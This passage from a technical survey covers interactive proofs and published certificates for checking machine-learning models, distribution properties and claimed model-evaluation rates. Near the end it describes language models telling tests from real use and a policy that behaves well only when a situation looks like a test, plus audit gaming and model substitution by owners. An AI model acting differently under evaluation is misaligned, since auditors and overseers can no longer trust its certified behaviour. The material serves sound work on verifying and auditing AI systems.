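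Checking can take even fewer samples if the queries overlap heavily. Suppose an algorithm runs for 1,000 rounds, and in each round it divides the examples into 10,000 cells and queries the probability of every combination of cells. That is 2^10,000 queries per round, and Hoeffding's inequality would require on the order of 10,000/τ² samples. But the probabilities of the 10,000 cells determine all the answers, and an identity test can check those probabilities for all 1,000 rounds with about 700/τ² samples, ignoring constants.

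### Certificates that anyone can check

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier that takes part in it. Other users must either trust that verifier, whose data may not resemble theirs, or repeat the protocol with the prover. Ngo and Kim replace the interaction with a published certificate that any number of users can check against their own data.

Suppose a national bank trains a credit model with a deterministic algorithm that makes k statistical queries. It publishes the model h and the k answers. It doesn't need to publish the queries, because anyone can reconstruct them by running the algorithm. A million answers, each to the nearest percentage point or so, take up roughly a megabyte. A local credit union that wants to use the model then does the following:

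1. It runs the algorithm and supplies the published answer whenever the algorithm makes a query. If the algorithm doesn't output h, the credit union rejects.
2. It draws a random sample of its own applicants, independently of the certificate, and uses it to estimate the answers to all k queries.
3. It rejects if any estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3, and otherwise accepts h.

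If τ is 3%, the bank's answers and the credit union's estimates must each be accurate to within 1%. When both lenders have the same distribution of applicants, no estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2%, so an honest certificate passes. For 95% confidence, the credit union needs a sample of about 87,500 applicants for a million queries, compared with about 18,400 for a single query.

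The certificate is sound whatever data the bank used, even if the bank trained on a different population or invented the answers. Ngo and Kim call this property universal soundness. If the certificate passes, each published answer is within 2% of an estimate that is within 1% of the truth for the credit union's own applicants, so the answer is within 3% of that truth. The algorithm is guaranteed to output a good model for a distribution whenever all the answers are within τ of the truth for that distribution, so h is a good model for the credit union's applicants.

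The completeness guarantee is narrower because it assumes that the two distributions are identical. If the credit union's applicants differ clearly from the bank's on just one of the million averages, the credit union will probably reject, even if the model would work well for its applicants. But two very different populations can pass if they agree on the averages that this run of the algorithm used.

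The certificate saves data but not computing time, since every user has to rerun the algorithm. Ngo and Kim also give a differentially private version of the check, which protects users' data by ensuring that changing one person's record barely affects the probability of either verdict. This version adds noise when it selects the largest discrepancy between the estimates and the published answers, and bases its verdict only on the result. The number of samples still grows only with log k.

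### Public and hashed randomness

Many algorithms make random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network. A prover that made these choices itself could try many and keep one that leads to a bad model. In an interactive protocol, the verifier can instead generate the random numbers and send them to the prover. Ngo and Kim divide a run of the algorithm into epochs, each of which begins with fresh random numbers and then proceeds deterministically. An algorithm that is random only in its starting weights has one epoch, while one that makes a random choice at every step has as many epochs as steps. The verifier reveals each epoch's random numbers only when that epoch begins.

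The prover then knows the random numbers when it answers the queries, and can exploit them to some extent by choosing its errors within the tolerance. Suppose an algorithm draws 10,000 random plus and minus signs, makes 10,000 queries, and adds up the answers with those signs. Each answer may be wrong by 0.01. If the signs are secret, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically wrong by about 1. But a prover that knows the signs can make every error push the total in the same direction, so that it is wrong by 100.

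Public randomness is therefore safe only if the algorithm's guarantee holds even when the party answering the queries knows all the random numbers drawn so far. For other algorithms, the verifier can keep its random numbers secret, run the algorithm itself, send the prover one query at a time, and check all the answers at the end. The verifier still needs only on the order of log k/τ² samples, but the exchange doesn't produce a certificate that others can check.

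To publish a certificate for a randomized algorithm, the prover needs random numbers that it did not choose and that no verifier sent. The Fiat–Shamir method, which dates from 1986, obtains them by applying a public hash function to the prover's messages so far. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random, and users can recompute it to check the prover's work. The prover can't pick the number directly, but it can keep altering its messages until the hash gives a number it likes. If the interactive protocol has a probability γ of accepting a bad model, a prover that computes t hashes can succeed with probability at most

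C(t + ℓ, ℓ)·γ

where ℓ is the number of epochs and C(t + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from t + ℓ. For a trillion hashes, the multiplier is about 10¹² with one epoch, 5 × 10²³ with two, and 3 × 10¹¹³ with ten. The method is therefore practical only for algorithms with very few epochs and a tiny γ. The user's sampling error is not multiplied, because the user draws its sample independently of the hash.

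Hashing also weakens the guarantee that users get. The certificate is sound only against provers with limited computing power, and the proof of soundness assumes a perfectly random hash function, which no real hash function is. Cryptographers generally regard such a proof as strong evidence of security, although in some known cases it does not carry over to real hash functions.

### How many queries verification takes

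Checking the answers to k statistical queries with tolerance τ takes on the order of log k/τ² samples, but PAC verifying a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d/ε². Ngo and Kim combine these facts to show that if τ is about the same size as ε, log k must be at least proportional to √d. A protocol that PAC verifies the class through statistical queries must therefore make at least 2^Ω(√d) of them. With d = 10,000 and a constant of 1, this would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ queries. The bound also applies to interactive protocols in which the verifier reveals its queries to the prover. A smaller tolerance permits fewer queries but requires more samples to check the answers.

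Mutreja and Shafer's protocol for unions of intervals avoids this barrier and runs in polynomial time. Its identity test checks pairs of examples for coincidences, whereas a statistical query concerns one example at a time. The barrier also doesn't apply to certificates that prove less. For example, a certificate for gradient descent with a million queries is feasible if it only has to show that the algorithm could have produced h from the user's distribution, not that h is close to the best model in its class.

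## Proving properties of an unknown distribution

In PAC verification, a verifier tests a prover's description of a distribution to judge a model, but other claims are about the distribution itself. The answers a language model gives to one prompt form a distribution, and so do the situations a negotiating agent meets. A model's owner may claim that the answers are varied, or that a collection of test situations covers many different cases. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies the same idea to the scores a model receives on random inputs.

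Suppose a company sells a stream of random test situations for negotiating agents. There are N = 1,000,000 possible situations, and the company claims that its stream draws uniformly from 500,000 of them. Without help, a buyer sampling from the stream needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples to check this claim, and on the order of N/log N to estimate how many situations ever occur.

### The model and its limits

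*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced interactive proofs for properties of an unknown distribution. The verifier draws independent samples from a distribution D over N outcomes, and the prover knows D completely. A property is a set of distributions, such as all distributions that are uniform over 500,000 outcomes. The distance between two distributions is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If P is uniform over all N outcomes and Q is uniform over half of them, the distance is 1/2. With probability at least 2/3, the verifier must accept a D that has the property if the prover is honest, and must reject a D that is ε-far from the property whatever the prover does.

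A verifier can check any property using a single message from the prover and on the order of √N/ε² samples. The prover sends a full description of D, with the probabilities rounded. The verifier checks that the description has the property (or nearly has it, because of the rounding) and runs an identity test to compare it with D. The drawback is the length of the message, which is about N log N bits.

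For some claims, the prover cannot reduce the number of samples the verifier needs. If the claim is that D is uniform over all N outcomes, the verifier already knows how an honest prover would answer, so it could simulate the prover itself. Any protocol for verifying uniformity can therefore be turned into a tester that uses the same number of samples. Since testing uniformity takes on the order of √N/ε² samples, verifying it does too.

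Keeping its coin flips secret lets the buyer verify other claims with far fewer samples. Suppose the situations are numbered from 1 to N, and the company claims that no two consecutive numbers both occur. The buyer draws a few situations, adds 1 to each number with probability 1/2, and asks the company for the original numbers. If the claim is true, the company can always answer. For example, if it receives 5,001, the original was either 5,000 or 5,001, and only one of those can occur in the stream. If all numbers are equally likely, the company has to guess, and with ten samples the buyer detects the false claim with probability above 99.9%. Chiesa and Gur's protocol needs on the order of 1/ε samples whatever the value of N, while a tester without a prover needs about √N.

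When the verifier can send only public coin tosses, the prover saves it far fewer samples. Chiesa and Gur prove that the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must then be at least on the order of the number of samples a tester needs. Public coins are as powerful as secret ones when both parties can read the input. They are weaker here because they carry no information about the verifier's samples, so the verifier can't question the prover about them.

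### Verifying a histogram

Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, give a protocol for every label-invariant property, meaning one that doesn't depend on the names of the outcomes. The number of outcomes that occur (the support size) is label-invariant, and so are the distance from uniform and the Shannon entropy:

H(D) = Σ D(x) · log₂(1/D(x))

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. A distribution that is uniform over K outcomes has an entropy of log₂ K bits.

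All these quantities depend only on how many outcomes have each probability. The protocol therefore aims to give the verifier a histogram of the probabilities. It sorts outcomes into buckets, each of which covers a narrow range of probabilities. If each bucket's upper limit is about 10% above its lower limit, a million outcomes need only about 160 buckets. In simplified form, the protocol has four steps:

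1. The verifier draws somewhat more than √N samples and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover tags each sample with a bucket, which amounts to a claim about its probability. The share of samples with each tag gives the claimed histogram.
3. The verifier draws a second batch and counts how often its members match samples from the first. It rejects if the number of matches for any common tag doesn't fit the claimed probability.
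4. The verifier works out the entropy that the tags imply, and uses a secret coin to test whether the true entropy is higher.

Suppose the company's claim is false. Half of the draws come from 166,667 favored situations, each with a probability of 3 in a million, and the other half come from 500,000 situations, each with a probability of 1 in a million. This distribution is at a distance of at least 1/3 from every distribution that is uniform over 500,000 situations. The company still tags every sample with a probability of 2 in a million.

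Counting matches does not expose this lie. With 5,000 samples in each batch, there are 25 million pairs, which would give 50 matches on average if the claim were true. The true distribution also gives 50 on average, because the favored situations match more often than claimed and the others less often. But the true entropy is 19.14 bits, while the claim implies log₂ 500,000, or 18.93 bits. Herman and Rothblum prove that, in general, if a distribution has the same rate of matches as a uniform distribution over K outcomes but is at a distance of at least σ from all such distributions, its entropy exceeds log K by at least σ²/32.

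To test the entropy, the verifier combines several fresh samples and hashes them into a short string. It then tosses a coin and sends the prover either this string or a random one of the same length. The prover must say which it received. If the entropy is as low as claimed, the hashed samples produce only a small share of the possible strings, so a prover that knows D can usually tell. If the entropy is clearly higher, the hashed samples are almost uniform, so the prover has to guess.

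The protocol thus relies on keeping the coin secret from the prover, and on keeping the second batch secret until the prover has assigned the tags. A prover that saw the second batch first could choose tags to fit the matches. The full protocol needs only one message in each direction, because the verifier can send an entropy challenge for every possible claimed value along with the first batch. It treats outcomes with probability above roughly 1/√N separately, since they occur often enough for the verifier to estimate their probabilities itself.

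The verifier's sample count, running time and communication all grow as √N, up to logarithmic factors and a power of 1/g, where g is the tolerance gap. No protocol can verify these quantities with many fewer samples, because the verifier learns nothing until it draws some outcome twice, as in the lower bound for PAC verification.

For language models, √N samples can still be far too many. Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Cryptography and Distribution Verification, with Applications to Quantum Advantage* that many distributions that are easy to sample have exponentially many outcomes. There are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the square root of that is about 10⁴⁷. A verifier would first have to group the model's answers into a manageable number of categories, and the proof would then be about those categories.

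### Making the proof feasible to produce

In the entropy test, the honest prover has to work out whether a given string could have come from hashed samples, which takes about N^(log N) steps or more. For a million outcomes, that is over 10⁸⁰ steps. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) replaces the test with one that an honest prover can pass using about N samples and N steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on g.

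The verifier now tosses a secret coin for each item it sends. On heads it draws the item from D, and on tails it picks one of the N possible outcomes uniformly at random. The prover tags each item with a bucket or with "never occurs", without knowing where the item came from. The verifier rejects if the prover tags any sample from D as "never occurs". It also checks that the tags on the uniform items fit the claimed number of outcomes in each bucket. It then counts matches as before.

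In the example, suppose the buyer sends 10,000 items, of which about 5,000 come from the stream. If the company's claim were true, about 2,500 of the uniform items would be situations that occur in the stream. In fact 666,667 situations occur, so the number is about 3,333. To hide the difference, the company must mark about 833 of these items as "never occurs". The rarer situations are the least risky to mark, but each is as likely to have come from the stream as from the uniform draw. If the company marks ten of them, it escapes detection with probability 1/1,024.

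Together, the two tests detect false tags. Consider all the samples from D that the prover tags with probability q. Counting matches forces their true probabilities to average q, and the uniform items force the reciprocals of those probabilities to average 1/q. By Jensen's inequality, both conditions can hold exactly only if every sample in the group has probability q. In the example, probabilities of 3 and 1 in a million average 2 in a million, as claimed, but their reciprocals average 666,667 instead of 500,000. Herman and Rothblum show that if both conditions hold approximately, the tags are approximately right.

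### Properties that depend on the outcomes' names

Many useful claims are not label-invariant. For example, the share of test situations that involve a promise depends on which situations are likely, not just how many. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) covers any property that a circuit of limited depth or a program with limited memory can decide from a full description of D. Limited depth means, roughly, that many processors working in parallel could do the computation quickly.

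The verifier and prover treat D as a long string in which each outcome takes up a number of positions proportional to its probability. They run an interactive proof of proximity (property testing with the help of an untrusted prover) on this string. The verifier can't read the string itself, so it asks the prover for the contents of chosen positions. It can work out the contents of some of these positions from its own samples. The prover can't tell which, so if it lies often enough to change the verdict, it will also lie about some of them.

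The saving in samples is small at realistic sizes. For a distribution over N outcomes, the verifier needs about N^(18/19) samples. When N is a trillion, that is about a quarter of N, and logarithmic factors omitted from this estimate could cancel the saving.

Cryptography gives a much better bound. In *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024), the verifier needs about √N/g² samples for any property that a computer can decide in polynomial time from a full description of D. The protocol is an argument, meaning it is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. The soundness proof also assumes the existence of collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A prover that has sent the short hash of a long text therefore cannot later switch to another text.

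One application is to check that a model makes nearly the fewest mistakes of any model in its class on a dataset of N examples. The verifier needs only about √N/ε² random examples from the dataset. The check does not show that the model will do well on new data.

The table compares the protocols, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε or g.

| Protocol | Properties | Verifier's samples | Length of messages | Honest prover's time |
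|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiesa and Gur, full description | Any | √N | N | Polynomial for feasible properties |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2022 | Label-invariant | √N | √N | More than polynomial |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2023 | Label-invariant | √N | √N | About N |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2024, proofs | Limited depth or memory | N^(18/19) | N^(37/38) | Polynomial |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2024, arguments | Decidable in polynomial time | √N | √N | Polynomial |

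### How much an honest prover must know

In all of Herman and Rothblum's protocols, the honest prover learns nearly the whole distribution, which takes about N samples or more. Some properties can be tested with far fewer. For example, a company could use about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 when N is a million, to check that its own stream is uniform over some set of situations. It might hope to prove the result to a buyer with little extra work.

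*Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) shows that either the verifier draws as many samples as a tester would, in which case it doesn't need the prover, or the honest prover draws on the order of N samples. The result covers arguments as well as proofs.

The proof turns any protocol with a less informed prover into a tester that works alone. An honest prover that learns about D only through samples can send them all at the start, and the verifier can then compute the rest of the prover's messages itself. Suppose a tester must decide whether D is uniform over half of its N outcomes. It creates a distribution that is uniform over half of N new outcomes and mixes it with D in equal parts. If D has the property, the mixture is uniform over half of the 2N outcomes. The tester shuffles the labels of the outcomes and draws the prover's samples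 only from the new ones.

The verifier cannot detect the forgery when D has the property. Its draws from the invented part match the prover's samples twice as often as they should, but its draws from D never match them, so the overall match rate is correct. If D is far from the property, so is the mixture, and the verifier rejects because the protocol is sound against every prover. The tester uses samples from D only to supply the verifier, so the verifier needs as many of them as a tester does. The forgery works as long as the number of samples the honest prover draws is at most a quarter of the number of outcomes in the enlarged domain.

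Similar bounds hold for other properties, such as having a k-collision probability (the probability that k independent draws all give the same outcome) below a given limit. Testing this takes on the order of N^(1−1/k) samples, but a prover needs on the order of N to convince a verifier that draws fewer than a tester would. A prover also needs on the order of N samples for the support size and the distance from uniform if the verifier's sample count grows more slowly than N^(1−c) for some c > 0. Testing these takes N/log N samples, so an honest prover needs slightly more samples than a tester. Herman and Rothblum leave open whether a prover would need only N/log N samples if the verifier drew N/(log N)².

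The bound assumes that the honest prover learns about D by sampling. It doesn't apply if the prover can calculate the probabilities directly, as a company might be able to do if it wrote the program that generates its stream. Couteau and colleagues respond to the result by studying other kinds of access, such as letting both parties choose the random numbers that generate each input.

### Keeping the verifier's sample private

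The protocols for label-invariant properties require the verifier to send its samples to a party it doesn't trust. This may be unacceptable if the samples are, for instance, medical records. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala et al., 2026) requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any exchange by at most a factor of e^λ, plus a small constant δ. A smaller λ gives more privacy.

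Strong privacy removes the advantage of secret coins, at least when each party sends one message. If λ is at most on the order of 1/√s for a sample of size s, and δ is small enough, Du and colleagues can convert any such protocol into one with public coins. The new protocol uses about as many samples and bits, and has nearly the same privacy. Privacy this strong lets the verifier choose its message so that two different samples from D usually lead to the same message. The prover can then use its knowledge of D and a public random string to work out a likely message, so the verifier does not need to send one based on its sample.

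With 10,000 samples, 1/√s is 0.01, so one record can change any probability by about 1%. Secret coins help again when λ is on the order of log s, but this gives almost no privacy, since one record could then change a probability by a factor of 10,000.

Public-coin protocols are easier to make private because only the verdict depends on the sample, but they can need more samples. The protocol in *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) uses about N^(2/3) samples, compared with √N for secret coins, and nobody knows whether the difference is necessary. Du and colleagues adapt this protocol to protect the sample with less overhead than a general conversion would add. In November 2026 they withdrew earlier claims about private versions of computationally sound protocols because of an error.

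### Proving that two distributions are far apart

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, avoid the √N bound by changing the claim to be proved. They argue that a buyer of data is more likely to want proof that the data are far from uniform, and seldom wants proof that they are uniform, since anyone can generate uniform noise. Proving that data are far from uniform takes a number of samples that doesn't depend on N.

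The verifier tosses a secret coin. On heads it draws an outcome from D, and on tails from the uniform distribution. It sends the outcome to the prover, which must say how the coin landed. The best strategy is to answer "heads" whenever the outcome is at least as likely under D as under the uniform distribution. If the distance between the two distributions is t, this strategy is right with probability

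½ + t/2

and no other strategy does better.

For example, suppose the buyer wants to accept if the distance is at least 0.6 and reject if it is at most 0.2. An honest company then answers correctly at least 80% of the time, and a dishonest one at most 60%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 rounds with a passing mark of 70% are enough for 95% confidence in either case, regardless of the number of possible situations, N. A tester without a prover would need on the order of N/log N samples. Herman and Rothblum had already noted in 2022 that one sample per round is enough for this task. Canonne and colleagues extend the method to other claims, including that two features of the data are not independent.

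The method works because a prover can show that two distributions differ by telling their samples apart. Failing to tell them apart does not prove that the distributions are the same, since a dishonest prover can always pretend to fail. An AI company could therefore efficiently prove that two hosted models answer a prompt differently, but proving that they answer it in the same way would be subject to the √N bound.

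Canonne and colleagues also consider two sellers who each know only their own dataset and want to show a buyer that the datasets differ. In the simplest protocol, the buyer secretly draws a record from one of the two datasets and asks the first seller how probable it is in that seller's data. The buyer passes the record and the answer to the second seller, who compares the answer with the record's probability in their own data and guesses which dataset the record came from. This protocol uses a constant number of samples, but it reveals part of the first seller's data to the second. In a more elaborate version, neither seller learns anything about the other's data that they couldn't have learned from the buyer's few samples.

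## Certifying how often a model behaves in a given way

An average score is a simpler property of a distribution than its entropy or the number of outcomes that occur, and it takes far less work to prove. To show that the negotiating agent accepts equal splits in 60% of situations, its owner needs only a sample large enough to estimate that rate, not one large enough to learn the whole distribution of situations. Couteau and colleagues give protocols in which the owner scores such a sample and the verifier checks a small part of the work.

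Developers often publish claims about their models without much evidence. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from evaluation reports and model cards (developers' descriptions of their models). Only 38.1% of the claims, and 26.3% of those about safety, had good support.

Let D be the distribution of situations, M the model, and φ an evaluation rule that gives 0 or 1. The claim is that the rate

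μ = P[φ(x, M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

is close to a stated value σ. The verifier must accept if μ is within ε_c of σ and reject if μ is more than ε_f away. The tolerance gap is g = ε_f − ε_c. For the 60% claim, let ε_c be one percentage point and ε_f three points, so that g = 0.02. The firm must then accept if the true rate is between 59% and 61%, and reject if it is below 57% or above 63%.

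The rule may also give scores between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy accepts. Couteau and colleagues convert these into yes-or-no scores by attaching a uniformly random threshold between 0 and 1 to each situation and counting a yes when the score reaches it. A score of 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time, so the average stays the same.

Evaluating a situation can take far more time and money than drawing one, since it may involve running a long negotiation and paying someone to judge it. To settle the 60% claim on its own with 99% confidence, the firm would have to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. By Hoeffding's inequality, this would require evaluating 26,492 situations.

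### Spot-checking the owner's answers

The simplest protocol lets the owner do most of the evaluations:

1. The firm draws m situations from D and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the agent on all of them and returns m scores.
3. The firm rejects if the share of 1s differs from σ by more than ε_c + g/2, which is two points here.
4. The firm picks some of the situations at random, evaluates them itself, and rejects if any score differs from the owner's.

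Couteau and colleagues set the sample size to m = 8·ln(2/δ)/g², where δ is the acceptable probability of an unrepresentative sample. With δ = 1% and g = 0.02, m is 105,966, and the true share of 1s in the sample is within g/4 of μ (half a percentage point) with 99% probability.

Suppose the agent accepts equal splits in slightly under 57% of situations. If the sample is representative, at most 57.5% of its true scores are 1s. The owner must report at least 58% to pass step 3, so at least 0.5% of the owner's answers, or about 530, must be false. A single random check misses them with probability at most 99.5%, and 919 checks all miss them with probability under 1%. Including the 1% chance of an unrepresentative sample, a false claim passes with probability at most 2%.

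The firm evaluates 919 situations instead of 26,492, but it has to draw four times as many situations as it would need alone. The reduction in evaluations grows as the gap g narrows, because the number of spot checks is proportional to 1/g and the number of evaluations without help is proportional to 1/g². The owner must send all its answers before it learns which ones the firm will check, since otherwise it could lie about the rest.

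### Checking a total instead of a list

The owner can also send just the total number of 1s in the sample. Aaronson, Gur and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*, give a way to check such a total by repeatedly splitting it in two:

1. The firm secretly picks one of the m situations at random.
2. The owner divides the list of situations into two halves and states the total for each. The firm rejects if the two numbers don't add up to the claimed total, or if either is impossible for a half of that size.
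3. The firm reveals which half contains its situation, and the parties repeat step 2 on that half.
4. When only the chosen situation remains, its claimed total is a single 0 or 1. The firm evaluates the situation and compares.

For example, suppose the true scores of eight situations are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the owner claims a total of six instead of four. The claim is too high by two, an average excess of 1/4 per situation. The owner might correctly report three for the first half, but it must then claim three for the second half, where the true total is one. The firm's situation is in the second half with probability 1/2, and the average excess there is 1/2. If the owner instead overstates each half's total by one, the average excess is 1/4 in both halves.

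The average excess per situation over the firm's random choice is 1/4, however the owner divides the lie. The excess for a single situation is always −1, 0 or 1, so it is nonzero with probability at least 1/4. The owner can't move the excess away from the firm's situation, because the owner states both totals before learning which half the firm will follow.

The same argument works for any sample. If the claimed share of 1s differs from the true share by more than g/4, each descent from the total to a single situation exposes the false claim with probability above g/4. So the firm needs 919 descents for the 60% claim, the same as the number of spot checks.

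Splitting reduces communication only when g is small. A list of scores takes on the order of 1/g² bits, while the descents take about log²(1/g)/g bits. At g = 0.02, the list takes 106,000 bits and the totals for all the descents take about 245,000. At g = 0.002, the totals take about half as many bits as the list.

The honest prover in Aaronson and colleagues' protocol reads the entire string to count its 1s. Couteau and colleagues apply the method to the sample instead, so the owner evaluates only m situations.

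### How much work is unavoidable

Couteau and colleagues prove that the firm must evaluate on the order of 1/g situations. Suppose an agent's true rate is just acceptable, and its owner secretly changes its behavior in a random set of situations with total probability 1.5g, which makes the claim false. If the owner answers every question as if nothing had changed, the firm can notice only by evaluating one of the changed situations.

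The two parties together must make on the order of 1/g² evaluations. If fewer were enough, a single party could play both roles, using the honest owner's strategy, and test the rate alone with that few, which is impossible.

When the situations come from the real world, the firm must also draw on the order of 1/g² of them itself. In the hardest case, each situation already shows what its score will be, so the owner's answers give the firm no new information. The firm's task is then like telling apart two coins, one that lands heads 59% of the time and one that lands heads 55% of the time. For the 60% claim, the proven minimum is 382 situations. The protocol uses 277 times as many, so a better protocol might need fewer, but the number would still grow as 1/g².

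An honest owner also cannot avoid a small risk that the protocol rejects a true claim. If the parties evaluate only a small share of all possible situations, they may by chance see only 0s even though the claim is true. A protocol that never rejected a true claim would have to accept in that case, so it would also accept an agent whose score is always 0.

### Rare failures

The owner's other claim, that the agent breaks a promise in under 1% of situations, can be checked without a prover. As with a supposedly perfect model, 299 random situations without a failure rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, ruling out a rate of g or more with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(1/δ)/g evaluations, which grows no faster than the number of spot checks in the protocols where the owner helps. The lower bound of 1/g² samples doesn't apply here, because it assumes rates well away from 0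 and 1.

An honest owner can fail this test. An agent that breaks a promise in 0.5% of situations satisfies the claim but passes only 22% of the time. To accept a rate of 0.5% and reject a rate of 1%, each with 99% confidence, the firm would have to allow some failures and evaluate roughly 6,500 situations without the owner's help. With that help, it would evaluate about 3,700, but the parties would need a sample of 1.7 million. The owner's help reduces the firm's evaluations much less for a rare failure than for a rate near 60%.

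### Real situations, generated situations and public audit sets

If the firm wants to use real situations, it must collect 105,966 fresh ones and show them to the owner. The parties can reduce this work if they both have a program G that turns a random number into a situation. The firm can then send a number instead of each situation, or send a short seed that determines the whole sample. The seed consists of two random numbers, a and b, that the firm picks, and situation j is the output of G on a·j + b, computed in a suitable finite arithmetic. The owner generates and evaluates the whole sample, while the firm generates only the situations it checks.

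Situations generated from such a seed are only pairwise independent, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Chebyshev's inequality does, but it is weaker and requires 4/(δg²) situations, or one million here. The owner runs these evaluations.

With a generator, many auditors can also share one audit set. The owner first fixes the model, and the parties fix the generator, the evaluation rules and a method for deriving the sample from a random number. They then wait for a public random number that nobody can influence, such as the result of a named lottery. Anyone can derive the same audit set from this number, and the owner evaluates the model on it once. If the audit covers k evaluation rules, the set must contain 8·ln(2k/δ)/g² situations. For 20 rules this is about 166,000, only 57% more than for one.

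Each auditor must still choose its own spot checks secretly, after the owner has given its answers. An unrepresentative audit set would affect all the auditors, so adding auditors does not reduce the 1% risk of drawing one.

The table compares the methods for the 60% claim. The firm working alone has 99% confidence. For the other methods, the probability of an unrepresentative sample and the probability of missing a lie are each at most 1%.

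| Method | Situations the firm draws or generates | Situations the firm evaluates | Situations the owner evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm alone | 26,492 | 26,492 | 0 |
| Real situations | 105,966 | 919 | 105,966 |
| Generator with a short seed | 919 | 919 | 1,000,000 |
| Public audit set | 919 | 919 | 105,966, once for all auditors |

### Whether generated situations resemble real ones

The result of an audit on generated situations applies to the generator's distribution. If the total variation distance between that distribution and the real one is at most τ, the real rate differs from the generated one by at most τ. For example, if τ is 5% and the audit shows that the agent accepts equal splits in 59% to 61% of generated situations, the real rate is between 54% and 66%. The same τ makes the claim about promises almost useless, because with a rate of 1% on generated situations, the real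 rate could be as high as 6%.

The protocols don't establish τ. Finding it is a separate statistical problem that can take more samples than the audit saves. There is also evidence that τ is often large. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) notes that methods for generating evaluation data often produce unrealistic, redundant or irrelevant examples.

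In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. They measured success by AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. An AUROC of 0.89 is possible only if the total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript is at least 53%. At that distance, we can infer almost nothing about real behavior from the transfer bound. The evaluations in the study were mostly existing benchmarks, which their designers didn't necessarily intend to resemble real use, so a generator built for that purpose might produce more realistic transcripts.

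A model that can recognize a test may behave differently in one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that recognition may be hard to prevent for high-stakes tasks, because developers probably don't yet use models for them, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. In the worst case, a policy behaves well exactly when a situation looks generated, and its real rate of good behavior can then differ from the certified rate by the full τ.

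Couteau and colleagues therefore present a trade-off. Using generated situations instead of real ones greatly reduces the verifier's work but weakens the guarantee about real use. The firm in the running example could compromise by using the generator for most claims and collecting real situations for the few that matter most.

### Changes to the model and misplaced trust

The proof covers one fixed model, generator and evaluation rule. As with any test sample, the owner must fix the model before seeing the audit set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could certify a model at over 99% accuracy on an audit dataset even though it scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

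The model needs a new audit after an update, preferably on a new audit set, since the owner has seen the old one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a validity period for audit findings, with the expectation that auditors will revisit them when the system changes. If the model runs only on the owner's servers, the owner could use the audited version for spot checks and a different one for customers. The protocols don't detect this substitution, because they assume the firm can query the same fixed model as the owner.

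Auditors sometimes get less access than that. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation into how autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, raise a broader objection to technical verification. They argue that its methods rest on unexamined assumptions about how to turn a governance problem into a computation, and that dishonest developers can exploit the gaps. People may then trust a verified claim more than they should. Tamara Paris also co-authored the protocols for model evaluation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses the related practice of audit-washing, in which powerful interests use audits to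 appear accountable without being accountable.

The negotiating agent's owner, for example, could choose a rule that counts only written promises, or a generator that seldom produces situations that involve promises. The owner could then validly prove a low rate of broken promises. Couteau and colleagues require the parties to fix these choices in advance and state them as part of the claim. This lets critics see the choices, but someone still has to judge whether they are reasonable, and the protocol doesn't help with that.

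### Conditional rates, groups and calibration

The firm may care less about how often the agent breaks a promise overall than about how often it does so when it has made one. This is a conditional rate, and it is the ratio of two ordinary rates:

P[broken | promise] = P[promise and broken] / P[promise]

The owner can therefore prove both rates and let the firm divide them, but small errors matter much more when promises are rare. If one situation in 200 involves a promise, a gap of two points in the conditional rate corresponds to a gap of 0.01 points in the overall rate of broken promises. The formula for m then gives a sample size of about 4.2 billion situations. If the firm can see whether a situation involves a promise without running the agent, it would do better to discard those that don't, and would need about 21 million draws to obtain 105,966 situations with promises. A generator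 that produces only situations with promises would avoid the discarded draws.

Comparing how a model treats two groups takes at least four rates. In lending, for example, statistical parity means that a model approves the same share of applicants in each group. An auditor can check this from two rates for each group, the share of all applicants who belong to it and the share who belong to it and are approved. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, and also takes four rates. Equalized odds adds the same comparison among applicants who would default, for a total of eight.

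The parties must also agree on how to measure a difference between groups. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 51% and 50%. In relative terms, the lower rate is 50% below the higher one in the first case and about 2% below it in the second. Couteau and colleagues leave this choice open because it depends on what the auditor considers fair.

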